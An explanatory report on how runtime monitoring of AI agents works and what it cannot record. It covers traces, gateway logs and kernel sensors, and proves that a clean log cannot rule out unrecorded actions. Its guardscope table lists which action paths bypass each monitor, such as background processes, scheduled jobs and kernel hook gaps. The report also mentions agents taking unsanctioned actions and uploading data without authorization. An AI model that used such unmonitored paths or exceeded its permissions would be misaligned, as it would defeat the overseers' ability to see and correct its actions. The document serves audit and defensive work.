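# What Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents Cannot See, and How Auditors Should Say So

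## What an AI agent does and what its monitor records

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means recording what an agent does while it works and reviewing the record for mistakes or policy breaches. Companies use it to supervise agents that act for long stretches without a person watching, and auditors later use the same records to judge whether the agents followed their rules. A monitor records only the activity that passes through the points where it is installed, so the value of its records as evidence depends on where those points are and what the agent can do elsewhere.

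### The agent, its harness and its tools

An AI agent consists of a language model and an agent harness, the software that lets the model act. The model only produces text. The harness sends it a task and a list of tools, reads its output, and carries out any operation requested in the text. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent as a model, a framework for executing tools, and a control loop. The loop lets the agent work through a long task. After each operation, the harness adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

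An agent requests an operation by making a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments, much as a line of code calls a function. Some tools are narrow, such as one that looks up an exchange rate. A shell tool is much broader because it accepts any command the operating system can run, and a single command can start a script that performs many more operations.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) reproduces part of a run in which an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. Over fifteen steps, it read the instructions, listed the titles, picked out three entries with odd identifiers, looked titles up in Crossref (a public registry of scholarly works) and tried two search engines. It also started a ready-made script for searching Google Scholar, which failed because a component was missing. It then wrote three titles to an answer file and passed all nine tests.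 No person chose any of these steps. Such agents typically run with their user's privileges, as Bühler and colleagues note, so they can usually reach whatever the user can.

### An agent that pays invoices

The firm and records in this example are invented. The firm has an agent in its accounts department that reads supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, and pays the ones that match. The payment tool, `pay_invoice`, sends its requests through a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that can record, check or refuse each request. Firm policy allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list, and only up to €5,000. The agent also has a shell tool for converting invoices, which arrive as scans in a dozen formats.

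Suppose an invoice for €1,840 arrives from supplier S-118.

1. The harness puts the text of the invoice and the purchase order into the model's input. The model outputs a call to `pay_invoice` with the invoice number, the supplier and the amount.
2. The harness reads the call, notes it in its own record, and sends a request to the gateway.
3. The gateway compares the request with the payment rules, writes a log entry, and forwards the request to the bank.
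4. The bank moves the money.
5. A confirmation travels back through the gateway and the harness and becomes part of the model's next input.

The action path is the route from the model's output to the movement of money. A shell command takes a different path, from the model to the harness to the operating system, which doesn't involve the gateway unless the command starts a program that contacts it.

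### What each record contains

A trace is the record of one run from beginning to end, and the harness usually writes it. Its parts are spans, each covering one operation. A trace of the invoice run might look like this:

```
trace 7c1e   task "pay due invoices"   agent ap-agent/1.8
  span 01   model call
  span 02   tool call   read_file
  span 03   model call
  span 04   tool call   pay_invoice
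  span 05   model call
  span 06   tool call   run_shell
```

Opening one span brings up its details, normally the start and end times, the arguments and the result:

```
span 04   trace 7c1e   tool pay_invoice
  start 09:14:02.180   end 09:14:03.020
  arguments   invoice INV-2041, supplier S-118, EUR 1840.00
  result      accepted, bank reference P-9930
```

Many harnesses also keep the reasoning text that the model produced before each call. Bühler and colleagues call such a log a trajectory, a series of triples that each contain a thought, an action and the result. Commercial tools for this layer, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, record prompts, responses and the tool calls that the agent's framework declares. According to Bao and colleagues, these tools capture only the events that the framework exposes.

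A gateway log has a different writer. The gateway produces an entry for each request it receives, whatever the harness wrote about the same request:

```
09:14:02.402   request g-5512   client ap-agent
  action    payment.create
  details   invoice INV-2041, supplier S-118, EUR 1840.00
  rule AP-3   decision allow   bank reference P-9930
```

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) follows one email through three logs in a teaching case with constructed records. An authorization server, which issues permissions, logged at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved a particular attachment for a particular recipient. The agent's own log recorded sending the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching fingerprint of the attachment. The finding that the email met the firm's policy rests on agreement among the three logs. Zhao points out that only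 a run record shows what an agent did, so a configuration that lists the tools it may call could not replace any of these logs.

Another kind of record comes from much lower down. Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start other programs, open files and make network connections, and each such request is a system call. A kernel-level sensor records those calls. For the payment to S-118 it might write:

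```
09:14:02.395   process 4127   program agent-harness   user svc-ap
  call connect   destination 10.0.4.12:443   result ok
```

This entry doesn't include the supplier or the amount, because the harness encrypts its message to the gateway and the sensor records only that a program opened a connection to an address. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to link an agent's system calls to its exchanges with the model. It records both, capturing the text of the exchanges before outgoing messages are encrypted and after incoming ones are decrypted, and labels each system call with the exchange that led to it. This added at most 8% to the running time of their three test workloads.

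For the shell tool, by contrast, the trace omits operations that a kernel-level sensor on the same machine would log individually. Suppose span 06 contains the command `python convert_invoices.py`. The trace then records only that command and whatever text the script printed. It doesn't record which files the script opened, which hosts it contacted or which other programs it started, and Bühler and colleagues give this as the reason a trajectory is incomplete.

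### Routed activity and unobserved paths

The observation layer is the set of components that record what an agent does. In the firm's basic set-up, these are the harness's trace and the gateway's log, and the firm could add a kernel-level sensor. Each component has recording points, the places on an action path where it writes an entry. Routed activity is the set of actions whose path crosses at least one recording point. An action path that crosses none is an unobserved path.

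Whether an action counts as routed depends on what the auditor counts as one action. The command that starts the conversion script is routed activity, because the harness records it. If the script then opens a connection to an outside host, neither the harness nor the gateway logs that connection. The connection therefore took an unobserved path if the auditor counts it as a separate action, even though the command that led to it is in the trace. A kernel-level sensor on the machine would make the connection routed activity too. An auditor told that "the monitor covers the agent's shell use" should ask whether this includes what the commands do or only the commands themselves, before examining which actions each monitoring position can record.

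### Coverage, monitorability, detection and enforcement

An auditor can ask whether any component recorded the €1,840 payment (coverage), whether a reader could judge from the entry if the payment was proper (monitorability), whether anyone noticed if it broke the rules (detection), and whether anything could have stopped it (enforcement). Discussions of monitoring often fail to distinguish these, although a system can do well on one and badly on another.

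Coverage depends on where the recording points sit, not on whether anyone reads the log. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes a list of claims that independent evaluators could test inside an AI developer. It separates the claim that monitors are in place from the claim that they would detect an agent running outside its developer's control. Its coverage claim is that monitors run in every context where the developer deploys agents internally, which is coarser than the claim an auditor of the invoice agent needs. The accounts department would pass that test even though the script's connection left no entry in the log.

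The *Technical primer* (December 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The definition depends on existing evidence, so it cannot help with an action that left none. It also covers two separate judgements, since a reader may be able to tell that the agent paid S-118 but not whether it should have.

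A log entry can show that an action happened without giving enough detail to judge it. Zhao cites a draft internet standard on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If the gateway recorded only these fields, it could log "payment.create, allow" for every invoice without showing who was paid. An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can help a monitor judge its actions. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that giving a weak monitoring model access to this reasoning improved monitorability. But according to Bühler and colleagues, some providers now return it only in encrypted form, which leaves a log of actions with no stated purpose.

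AISI used a second wording on the same day in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way. This wording makes detection part of the definition. The primer's version is more useful for audit work, because a log can be legible even if nobody has read it.

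Detection requires a person or program to review the record and raise an alarm. Taylor and colleagues write that this job is now commonly given to a second language model. OpenAI described a large system of this kind in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first screen signals from inside the model. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and if it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs events. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen, which helps catch activity the classifiers misjudged but not activity that never reached them.

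Enforcement is the power to stop an action before it takes effect, and it depends on timing. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing some of its internal activity at least once every 30 minutes. In the invoice example, the money is gone within a second, so review on that schedule could prevent a second bad payment but not the first. The gateway can refuse the first because the request has to wait there for a decision. After several AI models took unsanctioned actions during evaluations in 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in the centre's statement that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

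Another email in Zhao's teaching case was well recorded, but no control stopped it. The agent sent a document to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The agent's log and the mail gateway's log both contain the email, and their fingerprints of the attachment match. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it. An auditor can therefore establish the breach with some confidence, weeks later. The mail gateway delivered the email without checking for a permission, and Zhao's list of remedies includes adding that check. Conversely, a firewall with logging switched off can block a connection without recording it.

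### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Rules that depend on monitoring are being introduced faster than the monitoring is being built. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, the duties apply to the two main groups of systems from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, a July opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that regulators and safety experts assume an infrastructure that banks, hospitals and other firms do not have. They rely on examples rather than a survey of firms, but their argument fits a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency. ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the main obstacles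 the report identifies. Gauci's (2026) legal commentary on the same report, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, stresses its finding that nobody has yet validated a method for monitoring AI systems in production.

Meanwhile, agents are taking more actions that need recording. According to figures that Srikumar and Nguyen cite, the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Bühler and colleagues describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent retrieved the right data, then uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without authorization, just so that its browser tool would have a web address to cite. The records people use to catch such failures may also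 be getting harder to read. Based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Srikumar and Nguyen attribute much of the difficulty to cost. A bank that used agents to take on new clients would have to store every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents. Even if the bank were willing to pay, the data would be spread across companies that do not share it. In the near term, they recommend logging selectively and monitoring heavily only where the stakes are high, and they cite network security, where operators learned to record perhaps one data packet in a thousand. This is sensible advice for a firm trying to spot trouble on a budget, but it means the firm decides in advance to leave some actions out of the log. An auditor who reads that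 log a year later needs to know which actions the firm left out.

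## Why a clean log cannot show that no unrecorded action took place

Suppose an auditor receives the invoice agent's records for March. The harness's trace matches the gateway's log, and every recorded payment went to an approved supplier and stayed within the €5,000 limit. The firm claims that every payment the agent made in March met its rules. The records support that claim only for the payments they contain, because they would look the same if the agent had also made a payment that left no entry.

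### The argument premise by premise

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A component writes an entry only when an action crosses one of its recording points.
2. The agent had at least one path to a payment that crossed no recording point.
3. A payment on that path would have left every entry in the log as it was.
4. The auditor judges from the log alone.

The auditor therefore reads the same log whether or not such a payment took place, and reaches the same conclusion in both cases. If the auditor concludes that no such payment took place, that conclusion is wrong in the case where one did.

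A monitor records only the actions that pass through its recording points. *guardscope* (2026), which derives what eight control designs would check, reaches the same result for gateways, which check only the tool calls that pass through them. Whether the agent had an unobserved path to a payment depends on the firm's set-up. The auditor doesn't have to prove that such a path existed, because unless someone has ruled it out, a clean log cannot show that no unrecorded payment took place.

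An auditor can sometimes still detect or rule out a hidden payment. The payment might change a later log entry, for example if the gateway also logs the account balance. The auditor can also use evidence from outside the log. The bank's own list of payments would show a hidden one, and proof that the network blocks every route to the bank except the gateway would rule one out.

### Same records, same verdict

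Zhao turns this argument into a proof, using a simple model of who writes which records. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. A world is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

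The auditor applies a rule to the records to reach one of three verdicts on the claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A rule that always returned "undecidable" would meet this definition but would be useless to the auditor.

Under Lemma 1, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in two worlds if it reads the same records in both and the claim is true in one but false in the other. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds. Of the other two verdicts, "supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

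Corollary 1 applies Lemma 1 to coverage. It assumes that every world could gain an action that breaks the policy without changing the independent records the rule reads. Under that assumption, a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false in a given world, "supported" would be wrong. If the claim is true, adding one such action makes it false. When the audited party leaves that action out of its own records, the rule reads the same records as before, so by Lemma 1 it must return "undecidable".

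The hypothesis holds automatically when the rule reads only the audited party's records, because there are then no independent records that could change. An auditor who has only the harness's trace is in this position, even if the trace is carefully kept.

The model assumes, in the auditor's favor, that independent writers make no mistakes and that the agent's team invents nothing. Without these assumptions, more worlds would fit the same records, and "supported" would be harder to justify. The proof also doesn't require anyone to intend to hide an action. In the invoice firm, the harness omits what the conversion script does because it has no recording point there, and the effect on the verdict is the same as if someone had hidden it.

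If another team runs the invoice firm's gateway, the gateway is an independent writer, and any payment that crosses it appears in its log even if the harness records nothing. Corollary 1 then applies only if a payment could reach the bank without crossing the gateway. Ruling that out doesn't establish the firm's claim, because Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions. The auditor would still need reason to believe that the gateway log is complete, and would have to check each payment in it against the rules.

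### Two worlds for one invoice

The two worlds can differ by a single payment. In both worlds below, the agent paid €1,840 to supplier S-118. In the second, it also paid €920 to a supplier that is not on the approved list, through a path with no recording point.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the bank made | €1,840 to S-118 | €1,840 to S-118, and €920 to an unlisted supplier |
| Harness trace | one call to `pay_invoice`, accepted | the same |
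| Gateway log | one request, allowed under rule AP-3 | the same |
| "Every payment met the rules" | true | false |

A more careful reader or a better classifier would make no difference here, because both worlds supply the same input.

In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) study a payment service that stands between agents and a payment provider and keeps a journal of every payment it admits. In a small simulation, they ran the service twice, and in one run they added a payment that bypassed it. In both runs, the service looked up the payments in its journal. The results were identical, although the run with the extra payment had captured 300 synthetic cents and the other had captured 200.

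The lookups missed the extra 100 cents because the service checked only the payments on its own list. An auditor who asks the bank to confirm each payment in the gateway's log would repeat the mistake, because the bank would accurately confirm them all. The auditor should instead ask for a list of every payment that left the account.

Nandi and colleagues also examined whether stricter checking helps. They compared two rules for judging the evidence from a payment period. The permissive rule checks the reported outcomes, and the strict rule also checks that the entries form an unbroken sequence and that the service had stopped admitting new payments. A generator produced 2,048 labelled records from 64 distinct inputs per rule, but the information available to the rules did not include whether a payment had bypassed the service. The strict rule gave the right answer when there was no bypass,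 but when there was one, it could approve a period in which a payment was missing. A payment that never reached the service was never given a place in the sequence, so its absence left no gap for the rule to detect.

Because a fixed rule cannot return two verdicts on one input, the outcome of these exercises follows from their set-up. They don't measure how often agents bypass a payment service, but they add to Zhao's proof by showing that it covers ordinary-looking checks, including checks for gaps. Nandi and colleagues conclude that coverage has to come from mediation, meaning that every route to a payment passes through the service. Their main theorem assumes such mediation.

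### Why one bad entry can settle the matter

Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent paid €7,300 to an approved supplier. That is over the limit, so the firm's claim about March is false. Nothing else the agent did in March, recorded or not, could make the claim true.

Zhao proves the equivalent result for policies that require approval of each action. If the records show an action and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, then "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records. The action took place in all of those worlds, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. It was also unapproved, because a complete log would contain any approval that existed.

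The difference arises because the firm has made a claim about every payment. One counterexample is enough to refute it, while confirming it requires an account of every payment. Forty thousand clean entries describe forty thousand proper payments but provide no information about a payment that has no entry, and doubling the number of entries would not change that.

A log entry for a payment can prove a breach only if it shows that the agent made the payment, which it doesn't if staff use the same account. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete. Zhao's teaching case includes an email with no surviving record of approval because the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Reporting a breach on that basis would be an error, since the email may have been approved.

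### How far a clean log should lower suspicion

Lemma 1 deals with verdicts that must never be wrong, but most auditors work with probabilities. They might object that a clean log is still some evidence that the agent made no hidden payments, because such payments would probably have shown up. Whether this is right depends on how likely the observation layer was to record them.

Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 months like this March, the agent made a payment through a hidden path. The 10% rate is illustrative, not an estimate for any real agent. Suppose also that the log is clean whenever the agent made no hidden payment. If the layer has no recording point on the hidden path, and the payment changes nothing else that the layer records, all 1,000 logs are clean. An auditor who reads one of them should still put the chance of a hidden payment at 10%.

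If the layer would record half of such uses, 50 of the 100 bad months produce a suspicious log. That leaves 950 clean logs, of which 50 come from months with a hidden payment, so the chance of a hidden payment after a clean log falls to about 5.3%. In general, if p is the prior probability of a hidden payment and c is the probability that the layer would record the use, the chance after a clean log is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

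| Chance that the layer would record a hidden use | Chance of a hidden use after a clean log |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The objection therefore holds for paths the layer partly covers, but not for paths it doesn't cover at all. False alarms don't change this for the uncovered paths. *The Agent Knew* (2026) contains a lemma about two versions of a task that are identical until a decisive fact becomes visible to the agent. Before that step, the agent's context has the same probability distribution in both versions, so any monitor that works from the context raises an alarm equally often in both and does no better than chance at telling them apart. Equal alarm rates cancel out of the calculation, so the auditor's 10% doesn't change.

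Several clean months in a row may or may not be stronger evidence than one. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that an agent is dishonest, and that a dishonest agent would use one of the paths available to it once a month. If the monitoring layer has an even chance of recording each use, independently of the others, five clean months reduce the chance that the agent has been doing this to about 0.35%. If the layer instead fully covers half of the paths and none of the rest, and the agent would always use the same one, the chance is 5.3% after one clean month and still 5.3% after five. "We would catch about half" could describe either case, so an auditor who hears it should ask which is meant.

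Auditors cannot estimate c from the log. If nobody used the hidden path, the log is clean whether the layer would have recorded 99% of uses or none. c has to be measured separately, for example by sending known payments along the path and counting how many appear in the log.

It can also change over time. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses "source health" to mean whether a recording component was working, and reliable enough, during the period in question. If the gateway's logging failed for a week, c was zero that week for payments that only the gateway would have recorded. The paper also states that its method cannot provide meaningful assurance if one adversary controls the monitored process, all the observation paths and the baseline for expected behaviour.

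### When a hidden action must leave a trace

Control engineers have studied how to infer an unrecorded event from later records, because machines often develop faults that no sensor detects directly. Sampath and colleagues set out the theory in their 1995 paper *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, summarises their definition of diagnosability as the ability to detect faults from partial observations in finite time.

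A discrete-event system moves from state to state through separate events, some of which an observer can record. The theory assumes that the observer cannot record the fault itself, because diagnosing it would otherwise be trivial, as *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) points out. Under the standard definition, the system is diagnosable if there is some number k such that, once more than k events have followed a fault, the observations no longer fit any fault-free run. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) gives the equivalent condition that no sequence of observations can come from both one of those faulty runs and a fault-free run.

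Lemma 1 applies when a world with a violation and a world without one have the same records. Diagnosability is the opposite condition, which guarantees that no such pair exists after a limited delay.

The invoice firm could create this condition for its payments by having the gateway log the account balance every evening and compare it with the balance calculated from the recorded payments.

```
                      what happened                   what the log holds
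no balance entry      pay, pay                        pay, pay
                      pay, HIDDEN, pay                pay, pay
with balance entry    pay, balance as expected        pay, balance as expected
                      pay, HIDDEN, balance 920 short  pay, balance 920 short
```

The two histories leave the same log unless it includes the balance entry. The hidden €920 payment is missing from the log either way, but the balance entry shows a shortfall that same evening that no fault-free history of this account would produce.

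That last condition is easy to break. If staff sometimes pay suppliers from the same account by hand, and the log omits those payments, a month in which the agent took no unrecorded action can also end €920 short. The two histories then share a log again, so Lemma 1 applies. To prevent this, the firm would have to give the agent its own account or record the manual payments as well. Bank fees and refunds raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

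A hidden action can also go undetected because its trace never reaches the log. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) assumes that the system never stops producing observable events. If the firm closes the account an hour after the hidden payment and no evening entry follows, the balance check never takes place.

Even if an unrecorded action is certain to leave a trace, the trace may appear too late for an audit. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares four small systems in which an error is invisible when it happens. The observer eventually learns of the error in three of them and never does in the fourth. In one of those three, the delay has no upper limit, because the system can produce normal output for any number of steps after the error. An audit has a closing date, so a trace that might take years to appear is of little use. Even a short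 delay matters at the edges of the audit period. If a hidden payment made late on 31 March first shows in the balance on 1 April, an auditor who reads only the March entries will miss it.

To prove that a whole system is diagnosable, an engineer needs a model of every run it could produce. Such models exist for production lines, but it is hard to see how anyone could write one for an agent with a shell tool. Diagnosability is more useful for particular effects, especially those that reduce something the firm counts, such as money or stock. Copying a customer file changes no total, so a later count would not reveal it.

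### Broader impossibility claims

Several preprints from 2026 make larger claims about the limits of checking AI systems, and they are easy to confuse with the argument about clean logs. Two of them concern prediction. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide, before a program runs, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. The paper proves that no set of rules whose evidence a machine can check will approve every safe program and no unsafe one. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

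The result has an asymmetry like the auditor's. Watching a program can confirm a violation, but no amount of watching it behave well can confirm that it is safe. The cause is different, though. This gatekeeper may read all the code and has unlimited time, and Pérez-Acle calls the remaining obstacle "computational, not informational". It arises because the question covers everything the program might ever do, whereas the auditor is asking about a month that has ended, and a complete record would answer that.

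*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle but remains impractical in the worst case. This result matters for approving an agent in advance, but not for determining whether a past month's log is complete.

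*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) examines "bounded verification", which means checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage of its development. For any such scheme that accepts a program whenever all the checked behaviour is correct, the paper constructs a sequence of programs that pass every check but violate the safety property at every stage. The construction assumes the checked inputs are known and makes each program behave correctly on those inputs and incorrectly on all others.

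The reasoning is close to Lemma 1, and it shows that passed tests cannot certify behaviour on untested inputs, but not that a log must be incomplete. A program has infinitely many possible inputs, so no finite set of tests can include them all. An agent, however, makes a finite number of payments in a month, and a gateway on the only route to the bank could record every one. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such programs are likely to arise by accident, so the result gives no estimate of how often real checks fail.

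*Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that any governance architecture "with finite memory and local observation" has a violation path that nobody can detect until it has already caused a breach. It credits the proof to *From Admission to Invariants*, an earlier paper in the same series, but the theorem there is much narrower and does not assume finite memory. That theorem says that a yes-or-no signal that checks actions one at a time against fixed rules cannot show whether an agent's overall pattern of behaviour still matches what its operators agreed to at the start. The proof needs that agreement to include some limit on the pattern as a whole, because the signal does capture a plain list of forbidden actions.

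Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent whose use of the two safest tools fell from 72% of its calls to 26%, while the signal showed no violations. The signal could not have shown any, because the agent had no access to the forbidden tools. Fernandez detected the change by comparing the full trace with a baseline from the agent's first 50 steps. The drift crossed the alarm threshold at step 256, about 200 steps after it began. This worked because the trace included every action, including the detail that the yes-or-no signal discarded. A payment on an unobserved path never enters the trace, so a comparison with a baseline can reveal it only if it changes something that the layer does record.

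## Which actions each monitoring position can record

If a payment leaves no entry of its own, an auditor may still detect it through another effect, but only if a component records that effect. The auditor therefore needs to know which actions each component can record from its position. *guardscope* lists 15 paths an agent's action can take and works out which of these paths a control would check in each of eight designs. The researchers then tested part of this analysis on running systems.

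A control here is any component that checks an action against a policy, as the invoice firm's gateway does. Each control in the tests recorded its decisions, so it recorded every action it checked.

### Fifteen paths in nine families

Four of the paths lead to a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent and answers its requests. The harness can call a tool server over the network, through pipes that connect the two programs on the same machine, or through another local channel. The fourth path is a nested call, in which a tool running inside the harness contacts a tool server. The invoice agent's `pay_invoice` calls take the network path, where the gateway is.

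Another four paths involve work on the agent's own machine. A tool can run inside the harness and change only memory, such as one that adds up the lines of an invoice. The harness can also open a file or a connection itself, or start a subprocess such as the conversion script. If a program keeps running after the tool call ends, *guardscope* counts it as a background process, because the check on the call doesn't cover what the program does later.

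An action can also leave through a direct network connection opened by the harness or a subprocess. It can go through a local intermediary, such as a database on the same machine, that acts on the request or passes it on. The agent can also delegate work to a sub-agent. If it hands a job to a scheduler, a program that the harness did not start carries out the job.

The last three paths involve no tool call by the model. Some harnesses turn the model's text directly into file changes. A harness may use its link to a tool server for something other than a tool call, such as fetching a document. A tool server may also send its own request to the harness.

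The researchers drew up this list by tracing how actions reach their effects in real harnesses, and settled it over several rounds of proposals and reviews with two AI models. Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove the list is complete, so an auditor can use the 15 paths as a checklist but should ask the firm's engineers whether their agent has any others.

### What each position would check

The first of the eight designs is a harness with no control. Three designs put a gateway in front of the harness. The plain version handles HTTP calls to tool servers and leaves the rest of the network open. A stricter version also blocks other outgoing connections, and the strictest also routes local tool servers through the gateway.

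Three more designs place the check inside the harness. One uses the harness's own permission rules, one combines those rules with a gateway, and one adds a policy engine at dispatch, where the harness passes a tool call to the tool. The eighth design places the control in the kernel.

*guardscope* classifies actions as checked, prevented or bypassed. An action is checked if its channel crosses an enforcement point, where the control evaluates it. It is prevented if a mechanism outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. It is bypassed if its channel crosses no enforcement point and nothing blocks it.

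Each of these outcomes describes a single control, so an action that bypasses one control may still appear in another component's record. A checked action may still break the rules, because a badly configured policy can allow it. When a network filter prevents an action, the attempt may be missing from the control's log, although the filter could keep its own log.

The table gives the outcomes *guardscope* derives. A dash means bypassed, and "depends" means the outcome depends on how the firm has connected its components. The three harness designs share a column because *guardscope* derives the same outcomes for all three.

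| Family | Action path | Plain gateway | Strictest gateway | Harness checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process | Tool that changes only memory | – | – | checked | – |
| In-process | Direct file or network operation | – | – | – | checked |
| Spawned process | Subprocess | – | – | checked | checked |
| Spawned process | Background process | – | – | – | checked |
| Outgoing network traffic | Direct connection | – | prevented | – | checked |
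| Outgoing network traffic | Local intermediary | – | – | – | checked |
| Remote tool server | HTTP call | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server | Call through pipes | – | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server | Call through another local channel | – | checked | checked | checked |
| Nested call | Tool that calls a tool server | depends | depends | – | checked |
| Delegation | Work passed to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
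| Deferred execution | Job passed to a scheduler | – | – | – | depends |
| No tool call | Harness acts on the model's text | – | depends | – | checked |
| No tool call | Other request to a tool server | depends | depends | – | checked |
| No tool call | Request from a tool server | – | – | – | checked |

The middle gateway design has the same entries as the strictest one, except that both local tool-server paths bypass it.

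A plain gateway is certain to check only one path, the HTTP call. The harness designs check five paths, and the kernel control checks 13. The kernel control has nothing to check when a tool changes only memory. It detects a scheduled job only if the job reaches a hook, a place in the kernel where the control is attached, when it eventually runs.

Actions can take five paths that pass through no checkpoint before the kernel: direct operations by the harness, local intermediaries, background processes, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server. An auditor who has only a gateway log and a harness trace should not expect either to contain separate decisions about these actions.

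The auditor needs to ask the firm about the entries marked "depends". A gateway checks a nested call only if the tool sends its inner request through the gateway, and it checks a sub-agent's work only if the sub-agent inherits the same controls. The firm can usually answer by looking at the configuration. Until it does, the auditor should treat the path as unmonitored.

Path counts weight every path equally, however often an agent uses it, so they don't measure the share of the agent's activity that a monitor checks. If the invoice agent makes every payment through `pay_invoice`, the plain gateway checks every payment while covering one path in 15.

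Most of the existing products that *guardscope* classifies occupy positions that cover few paths, and gateways are the largest group. Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit, the main gateway control in the tests, as application-layer middleware, not operating-system kernel isolation. Any control that works by placement is similarly limited to the actions that pass through it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) proposes an external gate for agents' actions, whose guarantees hold only if every path with side effects passes through the gate.

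### What the test runs measured

The researchers replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness in each design, without a language model, so that the attempted actions did not vary between runs. Seven of the actions were tool calls, some over HTTP and some through pipes to a local tool server. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or used the network directly.

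Before counting anything, the researchers made each control block an action that its policy forbade, and waited for the block to appear in its records. Otherwise, a control that had started but was not yet working would have produced false bypasses. Tracee, a kernel-level sensor, ran throughout, and the researchers checked each control's records against Tracee's.

The kernel control in the tests is ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine that attaches to hooks for operations such as starting a program, opening a file and making a connection.

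| Control | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | eight bypassed |
| Gateway with other connections blocked | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other connections blocked | seven checked | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Harness checks, with or without a gateway | seven checked | eight bypassed |
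| ActPlane in the kernel | seven bypassed | seven checked, one bypassed |

In principle, the kernel position has the broadest coverage and checks both tool-call paths in the workload. But ActPlane, the control at that position, missed 8 of the 15 actions. It checked none of the seven tool calls, and it missed one direct network action because of a documented gap in its hooks.

*guardscope* nevertheless reports that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes, including those for the kernel. It counts the kernel outcomes as confirmed because it treats the kernel column as an upper bound on what a control there could check. Such a bound is hard to refute, since even a control that checked nothing would stay within it. The runs are better evidence for the gateway and harness columns, where the table's predictions for the tested actions were definite and matched the results.

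*guardscope* attributes the missed tool calls to the hooks that ActPlane deploys. Zheng and colleagues do list a hook for opening network connections, and an HTTP call needs a connection. The calls may still be missed because a harness can send many requests over a connection it already has open, so a connection event need not correspond to any one tool call. ActPlane guarantees only that it checks every event that reaches a hook the operator has configured.

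When a firm tells an auditor it has "kernel-level monitoring", the auditor should therefore ask for the list of hooks and the operating system version. The version matters because ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

The workload used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local calls through pipes, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The entries for the other 11, including every "depends", are based on reasoning alone.

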